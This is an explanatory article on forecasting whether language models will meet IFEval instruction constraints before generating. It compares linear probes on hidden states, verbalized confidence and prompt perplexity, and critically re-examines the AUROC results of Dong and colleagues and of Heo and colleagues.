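# Predicting whether a language model will follow an instruction before it generates: hidden-state probes, verbalized confidence and perplexity

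## What is predicted, the three predictors and how they are scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Users' prompts often set explicit requirements for the answer, such as a maximum length, a word to avoid or a format. Models often fail to meet them. For example, one test prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about the best way to get a good night's sleep. A model may well return a sensible post that fails because it has only 340 words. Researchers have asked whether they can predict such a failure from the prompt and the model's processing of it, before the model starts writing.

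Researchers have tried three main ways to predict whether a model will follow an instruction. They can ask the model how confident it is, measure the prompt's perplexity, which indicates how familiar the text is to the model, or train a small classifier, called a linear probe, on the model's hidden states when it finishes reading the prompt. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared all three and found that only the probe did clearly better than guessing.

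### IFEval and its pass-or-fail labels

Studying forecasts requires many prompts with undisputed outcomes. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) provides a set of 541, called IFEval. Each prompt combines a task, such as writing a blog post, with one to three instructions that a simple program can verify. There are 25 types of instruction, in nine groups.

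| Group | Number of types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Leave out certain words |
| Language | 1 | Answer only in Korean |
| Length | 4 | Write at least 400 words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript at the end |
| Detectable format | 6 | Put the entire output in JSON |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request word for word, then answer it |
| Letter case | 3 | Use capital letters only |
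| Start and end | 2 | Wrap the response in double quotation marks |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Each prompt comes with settings for its checking program. For the blog post, these are a relation, "at least", and a number, 400. The program counts the words in the response and returns pass if there are at least 400 and fail otherwise, so nobody has to read the post to score it.

If a prompt demands a particular closing sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type will make an exact text match fail. To handle such cases, Zhou and colleagues report two scores. The strict score uses the response as it stands. The loose score also tries it without the asterisks, without its first line, without its last line and with every combination of these changes, and counts a pass if any version passes. The loose score accepts the bold sentence, but it can also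 pass a response that breaks the instruction, for instance when dropping the first line brings an overlong response under its word limit.

Scoring can also count either instructions or prompts. Under strict scoring in 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of individual instructions but only 76.9% of prompts, because a prompt fails if the model misses any instruction in it. Dong and colleagues use the strict per-prompt score. Success below is usually judged by this measure, which requires the response to satisfy every explicit constraint.

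A checking program is especially useful for forecasting because its results don't depend on a judge's opinion. Many other benchmarks use a second language model as judge, and its mistakes would make it harder to measure how well a predictor works. In *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025) chose IFEval partly to avoid this problem.

The labels are mostly accurate but contain some errors. Dong and colleagues revised about fifty of the 541 prompts. More than half of these asked for all capitals or all lowercase without mentioning English, although the checker accepts only English. Others had worse faults, such as a prompt that asked for the letter "o" at least six times while its checker required fewer than six. A few were impossible to follow because they told the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to use no commas.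 A predictor that forecasts success on such a prompt is penalized for an error in the benchmark.

The checker also tests only the stated constraints, so the word "sleep" typed 400 times would pass as a blog post. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that the main task has no effect on the IFEval score, and *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the scores can overestimate a model's ability for this reason. Predicting success on IFEval therefore means predicting whether a response will meet constraints on format and wording, which even a useless response can do.

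Scores have risen well above GPT-4's 76.9%. Dong and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-5. Alibaba's Qwen team reports 95.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its internal numbers) that is small enough to run on a single large processor. The score tracker LLM Reference listed a top score of 96.8% among 151 models in autumn 2026.

GPT-5 scores 95.9% on IFEval, so it fails about 22 of the 541 prompts, too few to train a classifier and then test it. Researchers have to use weaker models, which fail more often, or harder prompts. Harder prompts are available in IFBench, a newer benchmark with 58 constraint types that IFEval lacks. On IFBench, Qwen3.5-27B drops to 76.5 and GPT-5-mini falls from 93.9 to 75.4. Some of that gap may come from training aimed at IFEval's 25 constraint types, and some from the new constraints being more difficult.

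### What exists before the first output token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the whole prompt, then generates its response one token at a time, with each token depending on everything before it. A forecast made "before generation" uses only what is available after the model has processed the prompt and before it generates the first token of its response.

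How accurate such a forecast can be depends partly on how the model picks its tokens. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token, so the prompt determines the whole response and whether it succeeds. Under random sampling, the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, followed 87.6% of IFEval prompts under greedy decoding, but when they sampled ten responses to each prompt, all ten passed for only 71.0% of prompts. For many of the remaining prompts, the outcome is partly luck, and a forecast from the prompt can at best give the odds of success. Both Dong and colleagues and Heo and colleagues use greedy decoding in their main experiments, which removes this difficulty but also makes their setting somewhat easier than everyday use, where sampling is common.

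### Hidden states and the linear probe

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer recomputes a token's vector from that vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

In these models, a token's hidden state can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In the sleep prompt, the hidden state at "blog" cannot reflect the demand for 400 words, which comes later. The hidden state at the last input token can reflect the whole prompt, and the model uses it to compute the first token of its response. Some papers confusingly call this position the "first token". With a chatbot, the last input token is usually not the user's last word, because the software adds a short fixed ending that marks the start of the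 assistant's turn. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a study of probes like these, examines the hidden states at each token of that ending, at every layer.

There is good reason to probe hidden states. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) reports that models encode features of the instruction at the last input token, strongly enough to be used for steering. When the prompt left out a format instruction, models produced the required format only about 10% of the time, and adding a suitable vector to their hidden states raised that share considerably. But a hidden state could represent "at least 400 words" perfectly and contain no information about whether the model will write that many. Dong and colleagues suggest that models may plan their responses before writing them, in which case a probe might be able to detect a bad plan.

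A linear probe looks for that trace in the simplest way available. Let h be the hidden state, w a list of weights of the same length, and b a single number. The probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid maps this sum plus b to a value between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as a probability of success. For example, if a hidden state had just three numbers, 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, and the weights were 1, 2 and 0.5, then w·h would be 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.4. With b = 0.1, the total would be 0.5 and p would be about 0.62.

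Researchers run the model on a set of prompts, save the hidden state for each one, and let the model write its response. The checking program labels each response 1 for success or 0 for failure. Researchers then use ordinary logistic regression to fit w and b so that p is high for the successes and low for the failures. The language model's own weights don't change. Using the probe takes almost no extra computation, since the model has to compute the hidden state anyway. Variants are common. *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, for example, drops b from its probe and also tests a small neural network as a probe for patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

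With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred training prompts, a probe can fit those prompts perfectly by chance, so it should be judged only on prompts it wasn't trained on. Researchers also usually try many layers. If they pick the best layer using the same prompts they report results on, the reported score will be somewhat too high.

### Perplexity over the prompt and over the response

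Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For tokens x₁ to x_t, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to token i after seeing the earlier ones. Take three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average of their negative logarithms is 1.386, and exp(1.386) is 4: on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. Low perplexity means familiar text.

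The formula works for any text, which has caused some confusion between studies. Dong and colleagues apply it to the prompt to measure how familiar the request is, so they can compute it as soon as the model has read the prompt. Heo and colleagues apply it to the response, where the xᵢ are the tokens the model wrote, each conditioned on the prompt and the earlier part of the response. This measures how predictable the answer was and can be computed only after the model has responded. A poor result for one measure therefore doesn't show that the other would also do poorly.

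Prompt perplexity might predict success because a model should handle familiar requests better than strange ones. However, perplexity averages over all the tokens of the prompt, so the few that decide success may hardly change it. In the sleep prompt, for example, changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words" barely alters how familiar the text is, but it makes the task a good deal harder because the response can now also be too long.

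### Asking the model

Verbalized confidence is the most direct of the three predictors. Dong and colleagues show the model a prompt and instruct it to rate from 0 to 9 its confidence that it would follow that prompt successfully. Although the model generates this digit, it counts as a forecast before generation because it comes in a separate exchange, before any part of the actual response. That exchange requires an extra call to the model.

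Heo and colleagues use the same scale for a finished response and publish their wording. The model receives an instruction and an output, and must reply with a single integer from 0 to 9 and no explanation. The prompt asks for an "overall score", with higher numbers for better "overall performance". A model could reasonably interpret this as a request to grade the writing, and give an 8 to a well-written response that doesn't follow the instruction. A low result for self-report may therefore be partly due to how the question is worded.

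### AUROC

The probe outputs a probability, perplexity can run into the hundreds, and verbalized confidence is a digit. Because these scales differ, researchers compare the predictors using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which depends only on how each predictor ranks the prompts. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. For perplexity, researchers first flip the sign so that familiar prompts rank higher.

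Suppose a predictor scores six prompts. It gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to the three prompts the model followed, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 to the three the model failed. Pairing each success with each failure gives nine pairs.

| Followed prompt | Against 0.7 | Against 0.4 | Against 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | right | right |
| 0.6 | wrong | right | right |
| 0.5 | wrong | right | right |

The predictor ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5 on average. A value well below 0.5 means that the scores are informative but tend to rank pairs in reverse.

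Ties count half. If a model answers "9" to every question about its confidence, all nine pairs are ties and the AUROC is 4.5/9 = 0.5, the same as random guessing. Ties also hurt any predictor with a coarse scale, though less severely. If the followed prompts get 9, 9 and 8 and the failed ones get 9, 8 and 8, the followed prompts tend to score higher, but four of the nine pairs are ties and the AUROC is only 0.67.

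AUROC is useful because the model's general competence does not raise a predictor's score. A predictor that always forecasts success for GPT-5 on IFEval will be right 95.9% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

A predictor can, however, reach a high AUROC just by distinguishing between types of instruction. Heo and colleagues found that LLaMA2-chat-13B, an older model, followed 89% of instructions about detectable content but only 14% of those about punctuation. On a test set with equal numbers of both, a predictor that used only the instruction's type would reach an AUROC of about 0.88, but it would not help in choosing between two prompts that both forbid commas.

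### Calibration and discrimination

AUROC measures discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate successes from failures. It doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match actual success rates. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives cases an 85% probability of success, about 85% of them succeed.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without ranking prompts well, and vice versa. If a model succeeds on 85% of prompts and a forecaster assigns 85% to every one of them, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its scores don't show which prompts are more likely to fail. Conversely, dividing all six scores in the example above by ten preserves their order and the AUROC of 0.78, but the forecaster now gives each prompt at most a 9% chance of success, even though half of them succeeded.

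Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor discrimination. With enough labelled examples, one can measure how often responses scored "8" succeed and replace the "8" with that success rate. But if successes and failures receive the same scores, relabelling cannot separate them, which is why the studies of instruction following rely on AUROC.

### What a forecast would be good for

Dong and colleagues have prompt selection in mind, where several wordings of the same request are compared and the one the model is predicted to be most likely to follow is sent. A service could also pass a doubtful prompt to a stronger, more expensive model, or let the first model answer and check the output more closely. Heo and colleagues give the example of a counselling assistant told to avoid topics that might cause trauma, where a warning that the model may not comply could bring in a human reviewer.

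A program can check IFEval constraints, such as word counts, after the response is written, so generating several responses and keeping one that passes is a strong alternative to prediction. Prediction is more useful when generating a response takes a lot of time or compute, when the user sees the text as the model produces it, or when no checker exists, as with the counselling assistant. However, most of the evidence comes from constraints that have a checker, because their labels are reliable.

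How accurate a predictor needs to be depends on how its warnings are used. If a model follows 95% of 1,000 prompts, it fails on 50. A predictor with an AUROC of about 0.78 might catch 60% of the failures while also flagging 20% of the successes. It would then flag 30 failures and 190 successes, so roughly one warning in seven would be right. That may be good enough for trying a second wording, which takes little effort, but it is a poor basis for calling in a human reviewer 220 times.

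## The direct comparison on reworded IFEval prompts

Dong and colleagues published their paper in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. The paper is mainly about how much a model's success depends on small details of a request, and only a short part of it covers prediction.

They first took 48 IFEval prompts that set a word count, such as the sleep prompt, and turned each into a template with a changeable number and relation ("at least", "at most" or "around"). The numbers ran from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, which gave 10,944 prompts. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose and fell sharply as the number changed. Going from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make the model fail on many prompts, even though any response that meets the first limit also meets the second. "Around" was the hardest relation.

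### Cousin prompts and IFEval++

To study this beyond word counts, Dong and colleagues built a benchmark called IFEval++. It keeps IFEval's 541 prompts and adds nine "cousins" for each, prompts with nearly the same intent. A language model wrote the cousins in three ways, producing three per prompt each way.

| Method | What changes | Version of the sleep prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Only the wording | Asks for a "blog-style article" of at least 400 words |
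| Distractor addition | An extra format demand, which the checking program ignores | Also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs |
| Reconfiguration | The constraint's setting, or the task if the constraint has no setting | Asks for around 450 words |

A second model, GPT-5-mini, screened every new prompt. It received the checking program's code and had to reject any prompt whose wording did not match what the program would test. When the researchers gave it 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, it missed three.

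Each case therefore consists of ten prompts, and the benchmark has 5,410 in total. Under its metric, reliable@10, a model passes a case only if it satisfies the constraints of all ten prompts. GPT-5 follows 95.9% of the original prompts but scores 78.4% on reliable@10, the smallest relative drop among the 46 models in the study. Qwen3-8B drops from 87.6% to 58.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 73.0% to 34.8%.

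Part of this fall is expected, because the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of attempts. *PrefPO* (2026), a paper on improving prompts automatically, notes that a prompt with a 95% success rate passes twenty runs in a row about 36% of the time. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance on each of ten cousins, it would pass all ten in 66% of cases, which is below its measured 78.4%. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B gives 27%, against a measured 58.8%. The measured scores are higher because failures are concentrated in some cases, which a model fails in many of their wordings, while it passes most cases in every wording.

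Part of the fall also comes from harder prompts, because the instructions for reconfiguration asked for constraints that were "more challenging" than the originals. But rephrasing alone has an effect. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% for the original and its three distractor versions and 88.7% for the original and its three reconfigurations. A model is also more likely to fail at least one of ten cousins than at least one of ten random samples from a single prompt. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed all ten samples for 85.6% of IFEval's prompts, but all ten cousins in 71.0% of cases.

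A model that follows nine rewordings of a prompt and fails on the tenth can evidently do the task, so Dong and colleagues tried using prediction to choose the wording.

### The three predictors on the same prompts

The comparison used two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the evaluation set contained 600 randomly drawn prompts that the model had followed and 600 that it had failed. All three predictors scored the same 1,200 prompts. The probe, a logistic regression on the hidden state of the last input token, was trained on another 200 followed and 200 failed prompts.

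| Predictor | AUROC, Qwen3-8B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Prompt perplexity | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Linear probe | 0.757 | 0.759 |

The probe ranks about three pairs in four correctly. The other two predictors are close to guessing on both models.

Dong and colleagues attribute the poor result for verbalized confidence to language models' general tendency to be overconfident. That explanation is incomplete, because poor calibration alone does not lower the AUROC. The confidence ratings must also cluster at the top of the scale, so that successes and failures get the same digit.

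They explain the perplexity result by saying that a model doesn't necessarily follow the prompts most familiar to it. They attribute the probe's result to planning before generation, but the AUROC can't confirm this, since a probe that only recognized the instruction type could also score well.

### Familiar wording and achievable constraints

The failure of perplexity is less surprising given what makes these constraints hard. Six strong models averaged 79.7% accuracy on prompts that require an answer entirely in capital letters, and 99.1% on prompts that require a title in double angle brackets. "Use only capital letters" is an ordinary phrase that any model has seen many times. Dong and colleagues guess that the difficulty arises while the model writes its answer, because models may not be well trained to recognize which tokens contain lowercase letters. They similarly guess that word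 counts are hard because the number of tokens doesn't always match the number of words.

If these guesses are right, the cause of failure has little to do with how the request reads. One IFEval prompt asks for a riddle about the inverse function with a title in angular brackets, which is an odd request with an easy constraint. A request for a blog post about sleep in capital letters is ordinary, but its constraint is hard. Perplexity would tend to wrongly rank the riddle prompt as more likely to fail.

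An earlier, well-known result seems to conflict with this. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) found in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that prompts with lower perplexity generally work better. They collected roughly a hundred or more wordings for each of nine kinds of task, such as translating single words or sorting news articles by topic. They combined every wording with 1,000 inputs, then compared its average perplexity with its average performance. On one set of news articles, the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.81 for OPT-175B, a large model from Meta, so wordings more familiar to the model strongly tended to give higher accuracy.

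They also used the finding to develop a method for choosing prompts, which is to write many paraphrases and use the three with the lowest perplexity. Compared with handwritten prompts, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points for OPT-175B and 2.3 for Bloom, another large model. But it lowered Bloom's accuracy on the news articles by 12.5 points, and OPT-175B did slightly better on film reviews with the less familiar wordings.

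Gonen and colleagues asked a different question from Dong and colleagues. They compared different wordings of one task over the same inputs, so differences in topic cancelled out. The 1,200 prompts in the Qwen experiment cover many different tasks, and much of the variation in their perplexity probably comes from subject matter and length. For example, a prompt for a rap and a prompt for a résumé differ in perplexity for reasons unrelated to whether a model can avoid commas.

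The outcomes also differ. For the news articles, the model has to choose the right label from a short list, and a clear, familiar question may help it recognize the task. On IFEval, the request is usually clear enough, but the model has to follow it for hundreds of words. Both Qwen models were also specifically trained to follow instructions, unlike OPT and Bloom. So perplexity could be useless for predicting success across IFEval prompts and still be somewhat useful for choosing among wordings of a classification question.

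Even there the evidence is mixed. *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) tested five models on six datasets, using 550 handwritten prompts that varied one grammatical feature or word at a time. The rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from −0.59 to +0.49, depending on the model and the dataset. Two of the models were trained to follow instructions, and the larger of these often did better with less familiar prompts. The handwritten prompts differ less from one another than machine-made paraphrases do, which may weaken the correlation. But perplexity is hard to use as a predictor if the correlation changes sign between datasets, because nobody knows beforehand whether high perplexity predicts high or low accuracy.

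### Sampling error, layer choice and labelled data

How precise are the six figures? With m successes, n failures and a predictor that has no information, the standard error of the AUROC is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

With 600 examples in each class, the standard error is about 0.017. Perplexity on Qwen3-8B (0.497) and verbalized confidence on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.518) are therefore consistent with guessing. Perplexity on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.529) is 1.7 standard errors above chance, which is only weak evidence that it predicts instruction following. Verbalized confidence on Qwen3-8B (0.549) is almost three standard errors above chance, so that model's stated confidence may contain a little information about whether it will follow the instruction.

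The formula assumes independent prompts, but cousins are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on the statistics of model testing, recommends standard errors that allow for grouping when questions are related. The grouping is strong here, since Qwen3-8B passed all ten cousins in 318 of the 541 cases and all its failures on IFEval++ fall in the other 223. If each case counted as a single observation, the standard error near chance would be roughly 0.025, and 0.549 would be only about two standard errors above 0.5. The probe's lead of more than 0.2 is much larger than the standard error under either calculation.

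The choice of layer made the probe look somewhat better than it is. Dong and colleagues tried different layers and reported the one that did best on the evaluation prompts, which was the 17th for Qwen3-8B and the 27th for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At an AUROC of 0.757, the standard error is about 0.014 for independent prompts. If thirty layers were equally good and their errors were unrelated, the best layer's measured AUROC would exceed the true value by about two standard errors, or 0.03. This is a rough ceiling, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their errors are related and the real inflation is probably smaller. Choosing the layer on a third set of prompts would have avoided the problem.

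The comparison is also uneven because the probe was trained on 400 labelled outcomes, while the other two predictors needed no training and work on a new model straight away. Some of the gap may therefore come from the training rather than from the hidden states.

### Cousins on both sides of the split

The way the prompts were divided raises a more serious doubt. Dong and colleagues describe the probe's training prompts as "non-overlapping" with the evaluation prompts, which means that no prompt appears in both sets. But they don't mention keeping all versions of a case in the same set. The original sleep prompt could therefore be in the training set while its rephrasing, with a nearly identical hidden state and usually the same outcome, is in the evaluation set.

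For Qwen3-8B, a random split would often put failures from the same case in both the training and evaluation sets. The two sets together contain 800 failures, a quarter of them in the training set. If all 800 come from IFEval++, they belong to at most 223 cases, an average of at least 3.6 failures per case. If a case has four failures and one is in the evaluation set, there is about a 58% chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set.

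A probe with thousands of weights could then learn features of particular cases, such as their topic, and score higher when those cases reappear in the test data. That would not help it on a new request from a user. The published figures don't show how much of the 0.757 comes from this effect. Splitting the data by case would show this without requiring new responses from the models.

### Choosing among cousins

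The aim was to pick the best wording of a request, which requires ranking the cousin prompts within one case. Even with the data divided by case, the AUROC would not test this directly, because it pools all cases and mostly compares prompts from different ones. A predictor could score well just by telling hard requests from easy ones.

A predictor that scored every prompt 1 in the 318 cases in which Qwen3-8B never failed, and every other prompt 0, would have an AUROC of about 0.84. Those cases contain 3,180 prompts. If the model follows about 87.6% of all 5,410 prompts, as it does of the originals, it has about 4,740 successes, and 67% of them are in those cases. These successes outrank every failure, and the other 33% tie with every failure, so the AUROC is 0.67 + 0.33/2.

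That is higher than the probe's AUROC, but all ten cousins of a case get the same score, so the scores can't help choose among them. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives about 0.74, just below the probe's 0.759. These scores aren't available before the model responds, so the calculation shows only that a predictor can reach an AUROC of 0.757 without being able to choose between wordings. A direct test would compute the AUROC separately within each case that has both successes and failures, then average the results.

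*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to such a test. It used ten paraphrases of each request in a small benchmark of everyday queries to test whether the wording on which a model would do worst could be identified. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses against its own, so the study measured general quality rather than compliance with a checkable constraint. Llama-2-70B-chat's average win rate was 54.86% on its best wording of each request and 9.38% on its worst. Some of that spread is chance, since each request had eleven noisy scores, including one for the original wording, and the highest and lowest of that many will be far apart.

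Cao and colleagues found that the worst wordings differed between models. Only about 2% of the worst prompts were shared by all the Llama models they tested, and almost none by all seven models. This rules out a general list of good and bad phrasings and favours predictors that use the model's own internal states. But neither the model's perplexity on the prompt nor its hidden states identified the worst wording. They contrast the perplexity result with that of Gonen and colleagues.

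The negative result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds. As *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes it, the analysis relied on principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which hidden states vary most, without using the outcomes. A probe is trained to find the direction that best separates successes from failures, and that direction may account for very little of the overall variation. The paper also reports that in Llama-2-13b-chat, the hidden state of the worst paraphrase was on average farther from that of the original request than the other paraphrases were, and larger distances went with larger drops in quality. This suggests that hidden states differ in useful ways between wordings of one request, but it is a tendency across many requests and is of little use for predicting whether a given paraphrase will fail.

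### Warnings at a realistic failure rate

Even if the probe's 0.757 fully holds up, its practical value depends on how often the model fails. Half of the prompts in the evaluation set were failures, but Qwen3-8B fails only about 12% of IFEval's original prompts.

To work out what happens at 12%, assume that the probe's scores follow a normal distribution for successes and another for failures, with equal variance. The distance d between the two means, in standard deviations, then follows from

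AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.757 gives a d of about 0.985. Put the threshold at the mean score of the failures and flag everything below it. This catches half of the failures. It also flags the successes that lie more than 0.985 standard deviations below their own mean, which is about 16% of them. For 1,000 prompts the result is as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
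|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Successes | 143 | 737 | 880 |
| All prompts | 203 | 797 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the 203 warnings, about 30%, are correct. On the balanced evaluation set, about 76% of warnings would be correct with the same probe and threshold. The model fails on 7.5% of the prompts that pass without a warning, compared with 12% of all prompts. With a stricter threshold, a larger share of warnings would be correct, but the probe would miss more than half of the failures.

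Dong and colleagues similarly call the probes "far from being a reliable predictor". They got much better results by generating several responses and keeping one that passed a check. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the best open-weight model in the study, had a reliable@10 of 71.0% with single responses. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both exceeded that with only three samples per prompt, and the gains levelled off at around twelve samples.

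## Probes on new tasks and on new kinds of instruction

Dong and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of about 0.76, but some of the test prompts may have been rewordings of its training prompts. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) separated training and test prompts more strictly. They tested their probes first on tasks and then on types of instruction that were missing from the training data. The probes did well on new tasks but hardly better than guessing on new types of instruction. The paper is a companion to the uncertainty study by Heo, Xiong and colleagues, and the two share three authors.

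### Five instruction types and a hundred tasks

In IFEval, each type of instruction comes with only about 20 tasks, and the tasks differ from one type to the next. If most of the résumés came with keyword rules and most of the poems with letter-case rules, a probe that seemed to detect something about the instruction might only be detecting the task. Heo and colleagues therefore built a cleaner set called IFEval-simple. They had GPT-4 write 100 tasks and combined each task with all five of these instruction types, which gives 500 prompts:

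- include certain keywords
- leave out certain keywords
- use a keyword a set number of times
- include a set number of placeholders
- end with an exact sentence

The details of an instruction vary with the task. A résumé might have to include the words "skills" and "career", while a joke about a programmer might have to include "syntax" or "code". The researchers chose instruction types that a personal assistant would plausibly receive and left out those they considered impractical, such as a ban on punctuation.

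They tested four small open-weight models: LLaMA-2-chat 7B and 13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Phi-3-mini. Each model answered every prompt with greedy decoding, and a checking program labelled the response. The researchers then took hidden states at three positions (the last input token and the response's middle and final tokens) and three layers (14, 26 and 32 in most of the models, and 16, 32 and 40 in the 13B model). They call the lowest layer "early", although it is almost halfway up the network.

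To test the probes on new tasks, they trained each probe on 70 of the 100 tasks and tested it on the other 30. They kept each task's five prompts together, so a probe was never tested on a résumé request that had appeared in its training data with a different rule. Both sets included all five instruction types. To test the probes on new instruction types, they trained on four types and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each type.

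| Model | New tasks, last input token | New tasks, middle of response | New tasks, end of response | New types, last input token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2-chat-13B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

These AUROCs come from the early layer, which scored slightly higher than the other layers before generation. The choice of layer made little difference for the LLaMA and Mistral models, but Phi-3-mini's AUROC dropped from 0.88 to 0.65 at its last layer. Across five random splits of the tasks, the scores before generation had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04, so the results on new tasks are well above chance for every model.

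### Where transfer fails

The averages for new instruction types combine scores that vary somewhat from type to type. At the last input token and the early layer, the scores for each held-out type were as follows.

| Held-out type | LLaMA-2-chat-7B | LLaMA-2-chat-13B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out keywords | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Include keywords | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
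| Keyword frequency | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | – |
| Placeholders | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact ending | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Phi-3-mini has no score for keyword frequency because it followed every one of those prompts, which left no failures to rank.

Each figure is based on at most 100 prompts. If half of them fail, the score of a predictor that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.06, and an uneven split makes it larger. Most of the figures in the table are therefore consistent with guessing. The 0.67 for LLaMA-2-chat-13B on keyword inclusion is at best nearly three standard errors above chance, and a probe trained partly on two other keyword rules may well learn something that helps with a third. But the same model's probe scored 0.45 on keyword exclusion, and one or two high scores among the table's 19 figures would be expected by chance.

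Four instruction types may be too few for a probe to find what they have in common, so Heo and colleagues repeated the test on a wider set. This set has 25 types with 20 tasks each according to the main text, but 23 types according to the appendix. The probes again failed on types outside the training data. The researchers conclude that the models have no "global" instruction-following dimension, meaning a single direction in hidden-state space that separates success from failure for every instruction. They suggest that success may look different inside the model for each type.

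### Before, during and after the response

The probes did about as well before the response as after it, but poorly partway through it. Heo and colleagues infer that a model's hidden state may already encode whether it will comply before it writes anything. They attribute the poor results partway through to the hidden state there mostly encoding which token comes next.

But this reading is hard to reconcile with the probe's scores at the end of the response. By then the model has processed its entire answer, and the text contains everything needed to judge compliance, so a probe that detected compliance should score much higher there than at the earlier position. Instead, the score fell slightly in all four models. The simplest explanation is that the probe uses information that is already in the prompt and that the response doesn't add to.

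### Predicting from the instruction type alone

A predictor that only recognizes the type of instruction in the prompt can reach a high AUROC when pass rates differ between types. The probe could do this in the test on new tasks, because it was trained on every type.

Suppose a model passes 90% of prompts of type A and 40% of prompts of type B, and a test set has 100 of each. There are 130 successes and 70 failures, which make 9,100 pairs of one success and one failure. A predictor that uses only the type scores every A prompt above every B prompt.

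| | 10 failures of type A | 60 failures of type B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 successes of type A | 900 ties | 5,400 right |
| 40 successes of type B | 400 wrong | 2,400 ties |

The AUROC is therefore (5,400 + 1,650) / 9,100, or about 0.77. That equals the probe's score for LLaMA-2-chat-7B.

The same calculation can be done on the real data because Heo and colleagues publish each model's pass rate on each type. Scoring every prompt only by its type's pass rate gives these results when all five types are pooled.

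| Model | Type's pass rate alone | Probe on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-chat-13B | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.91 | 0.88 |

A lookup table of five pass rates, one per instruction type, would beat the probe on every model. The table has a small advantage because its pass rates include the test prompts, but five averages over 100 prompts each leave little room for overfitting. The models rank in the same order in both columns. Phi-3-mini scores highest in both, partly because it follows all 100 keyword-frequency prompts. It follows about 71% of the 500 prompts, or 355. A predictor that gave the keyword-frequency prompts one high score and all other prompts one lower score would have an AUROC of 0.64.

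This comparison assumes that the probe's AUROC pools the five types. Heo and colleagues don't say whether it does, but it probably does, because a single split by task produces one test set of 150 prompts containing all the types. If they instead computed an AUROC within each type and averaged the results, the type could not help the probe, and 0.74 to 0.88 would be strong evidence that it can predict which prompts of a given type will fail. When a type is held out, the test set contains only that type, so the type can't help the probe, and the AUROC falls to about 0.5.

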